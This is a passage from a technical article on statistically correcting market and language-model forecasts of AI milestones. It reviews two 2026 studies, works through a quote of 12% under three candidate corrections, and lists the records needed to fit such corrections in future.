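*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (April 2026) applies this idea to language-model forecasts from the nine sources in ForecastBench. The correction has one slope and one intercept for all questions, plus an offset for each source:

p* = σ(a + dₛ + b · logit p)

Here dₛ is the offset for source s. The fitting procedure adds the sum of the squared offsets to the log loss, so an offset moves away from zero only if that lowers the log loss by more than it raises the penalty. If the log loss is a total over all questions and the quotes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the offset for a source with n questions keeps about n/(n + 12) of its unpooled value. This shrinks offsets toward zero much less than using 50 in place of 12 would.

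The paper reports small gains in preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. It measures accuracy by the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The ordinary two-parameter correction raised the index by 0.72 with market prices in the prompt and by 1.48 without them. The version with offsets raised it by 0.98 with prices and 1.80 without, so the offsets added only about 0.3 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the paper found no overall gain distinguishable from chance.

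Even these gains may be overstated. The test left out one forecast at a time, but forecasts for the same question on other dates could remain in the data used for fitting. The paper acknowledges that the test doesn't show how well the correction would work on unseen questions. The test also never left out a whole source, which would be necessary to check whether the correction carries over to AI milestones.

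Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested a system that combines an existing forecast, such as a market price, with forecasts from four language models. They fitted one set of weights to all sources together and a separate set to each source, then averaged the two, giving the source's own set a share of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of settled questions. They blended the slope and intercept of their benchmark, a market-only correction, in the same way. On 4,974 questions, the combined system lowered the Brier score from 0.07573 to 0.07319, or 3.35%.

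Little of that gain came from pooling. In a matched comparison, pulling each source's weights towards the general ones had an effect of 0.0002. The exact constant also mattered little. Trying constants from 10 to 200, along with changes to another setting, improved the score by at most 0.0001.

Tiwari and colleagues' validation is stricter in one respect, because each forecast used only questions that had already settled. But on a later set of 1,173 questions, held back for a final check, the gain was 0.0023, with an interval that includes zero (−0.0004 to 0.0049). They estimate that confirming the gain would take about 1,800 separate events, nearly twice the 947 they had. Both sets of questions also came from the same nine sources, so the final check didn't test the correction on a new subject.

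Their rules for missing data are still useful. The system does not change the existing forecast until 150 questions have settled, and it gives the general weights to a source with no record of its own. For AI, n should be the number of independent events. Thirty contracts on one leaderboard, with a correlation of 0.3, count as about three independent questions, so their weight should be 6% rather than the 38% that counting all thirty would give.

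### A milestone quoted at 12%

Suppose an exchange quotes a 12% chance that AI will reach a technical milestone by a deadline several months away. The log-odds are ln(0.12/0.88), or −1.99. Three corrections from earlier sections give very different answers.

| Correction | Reason to consider it | Corrected log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1.10 | Returns on Polymarket's technology contracts | −2.19 | 10% |
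| Slope 1.74 | Kalshi sports prices over a month ahead | −3.47 | 3% |
| Slope 1, intercept +1 | Past forecasts that underestimated AI benchmarks | −0.99 | 27% |

The technology contracts are the closest match in subject, but they cover much besides AI. The sports slope matches only in time horizon. A multiplier of √3, which made single language-model forecasts worse, would give almost the same 3%. The intercept of +1 is smaller than both of the rough shifts implied by the 2022 tournament.

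An analyst who wants one number can weight the three answers by how plausible each correction seems. Weights of 50%, 20% and 30% give 0.5 × 10% + 0.2 × 3% + 0.3 × 27%, or about 14%. This is close to the original 12% because the possible errors point in opposite directions, and it is no evidence that the quote was right. The weights are a judgment, so the analyst should publish them with the result:

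> The market midpoint is 12%, and our estimate is 14%. Plausible corrections give 3% to 27%, but no one has fitted any of these corrections to AI milestones, and the range is not a confidence interval.

The range matters more than the 14% for a decision. If a company would prepare for the milestone at any chance above 2%, it can ignore the choice of correction. If it would prepare only above 20%, the decision depends on whether AI quotes need an upward shift, and a more precise slope from sports won't help.

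The largest disagreement is the easiest to settle. Among 20 independent milestones quoted at 12%, the sports slope predicts 0.6 successes on average and the upward shift predicts 5.4. If the shift were right, there would be only a 0.2% chance of no successes. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 12% one would take about 1,000 such milestones, but few decisions depend on that difference.

### Records to keep

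A future fit depends on details that are hard to recover after a market closes. Tiwari and colleagues' records include the time of each forecast, when its outcome became available and which event it belongs to. For AI questions, a useful record would contain:

- the full question and settlement rules, with Yes always meaning that the milestone happens
- the best prices to buy and sell, the last trade and the volume, at fixed times such as 90, 30 and 7 days before the deadline
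- the original quote, even if the analyst also publishes a corrected one
- a label for the underlying event, shared by every question that the same release or leaderboard could settle
- the outcome and the date it became known, including questions that ended in No or that the exchange cancelled
- for language models, the exact version, the prompt and the probability from every run

Recording prices at fixed times matters because journalists and researchers tend to save prices when something surprising happens. A record built from those prices would make the market look worse than it is.

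Once questions begin to settle, the first step is to score the uncorrected quotes. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives the same rule for medical models, which researchers should test on new patients before adjusting. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* compares four options of increasing complexity: leaving the model alone, changing its intercept, changing its intercept and slope, and refitting it completely. With a few dozen AI results, an analyst could at most test for a large intercept. Testing for a slope needs a longer record. Collecting 207 unrelated AI events, with quotes spread evenly from 0 to 1, would take almost three and a half years if five settled each month.
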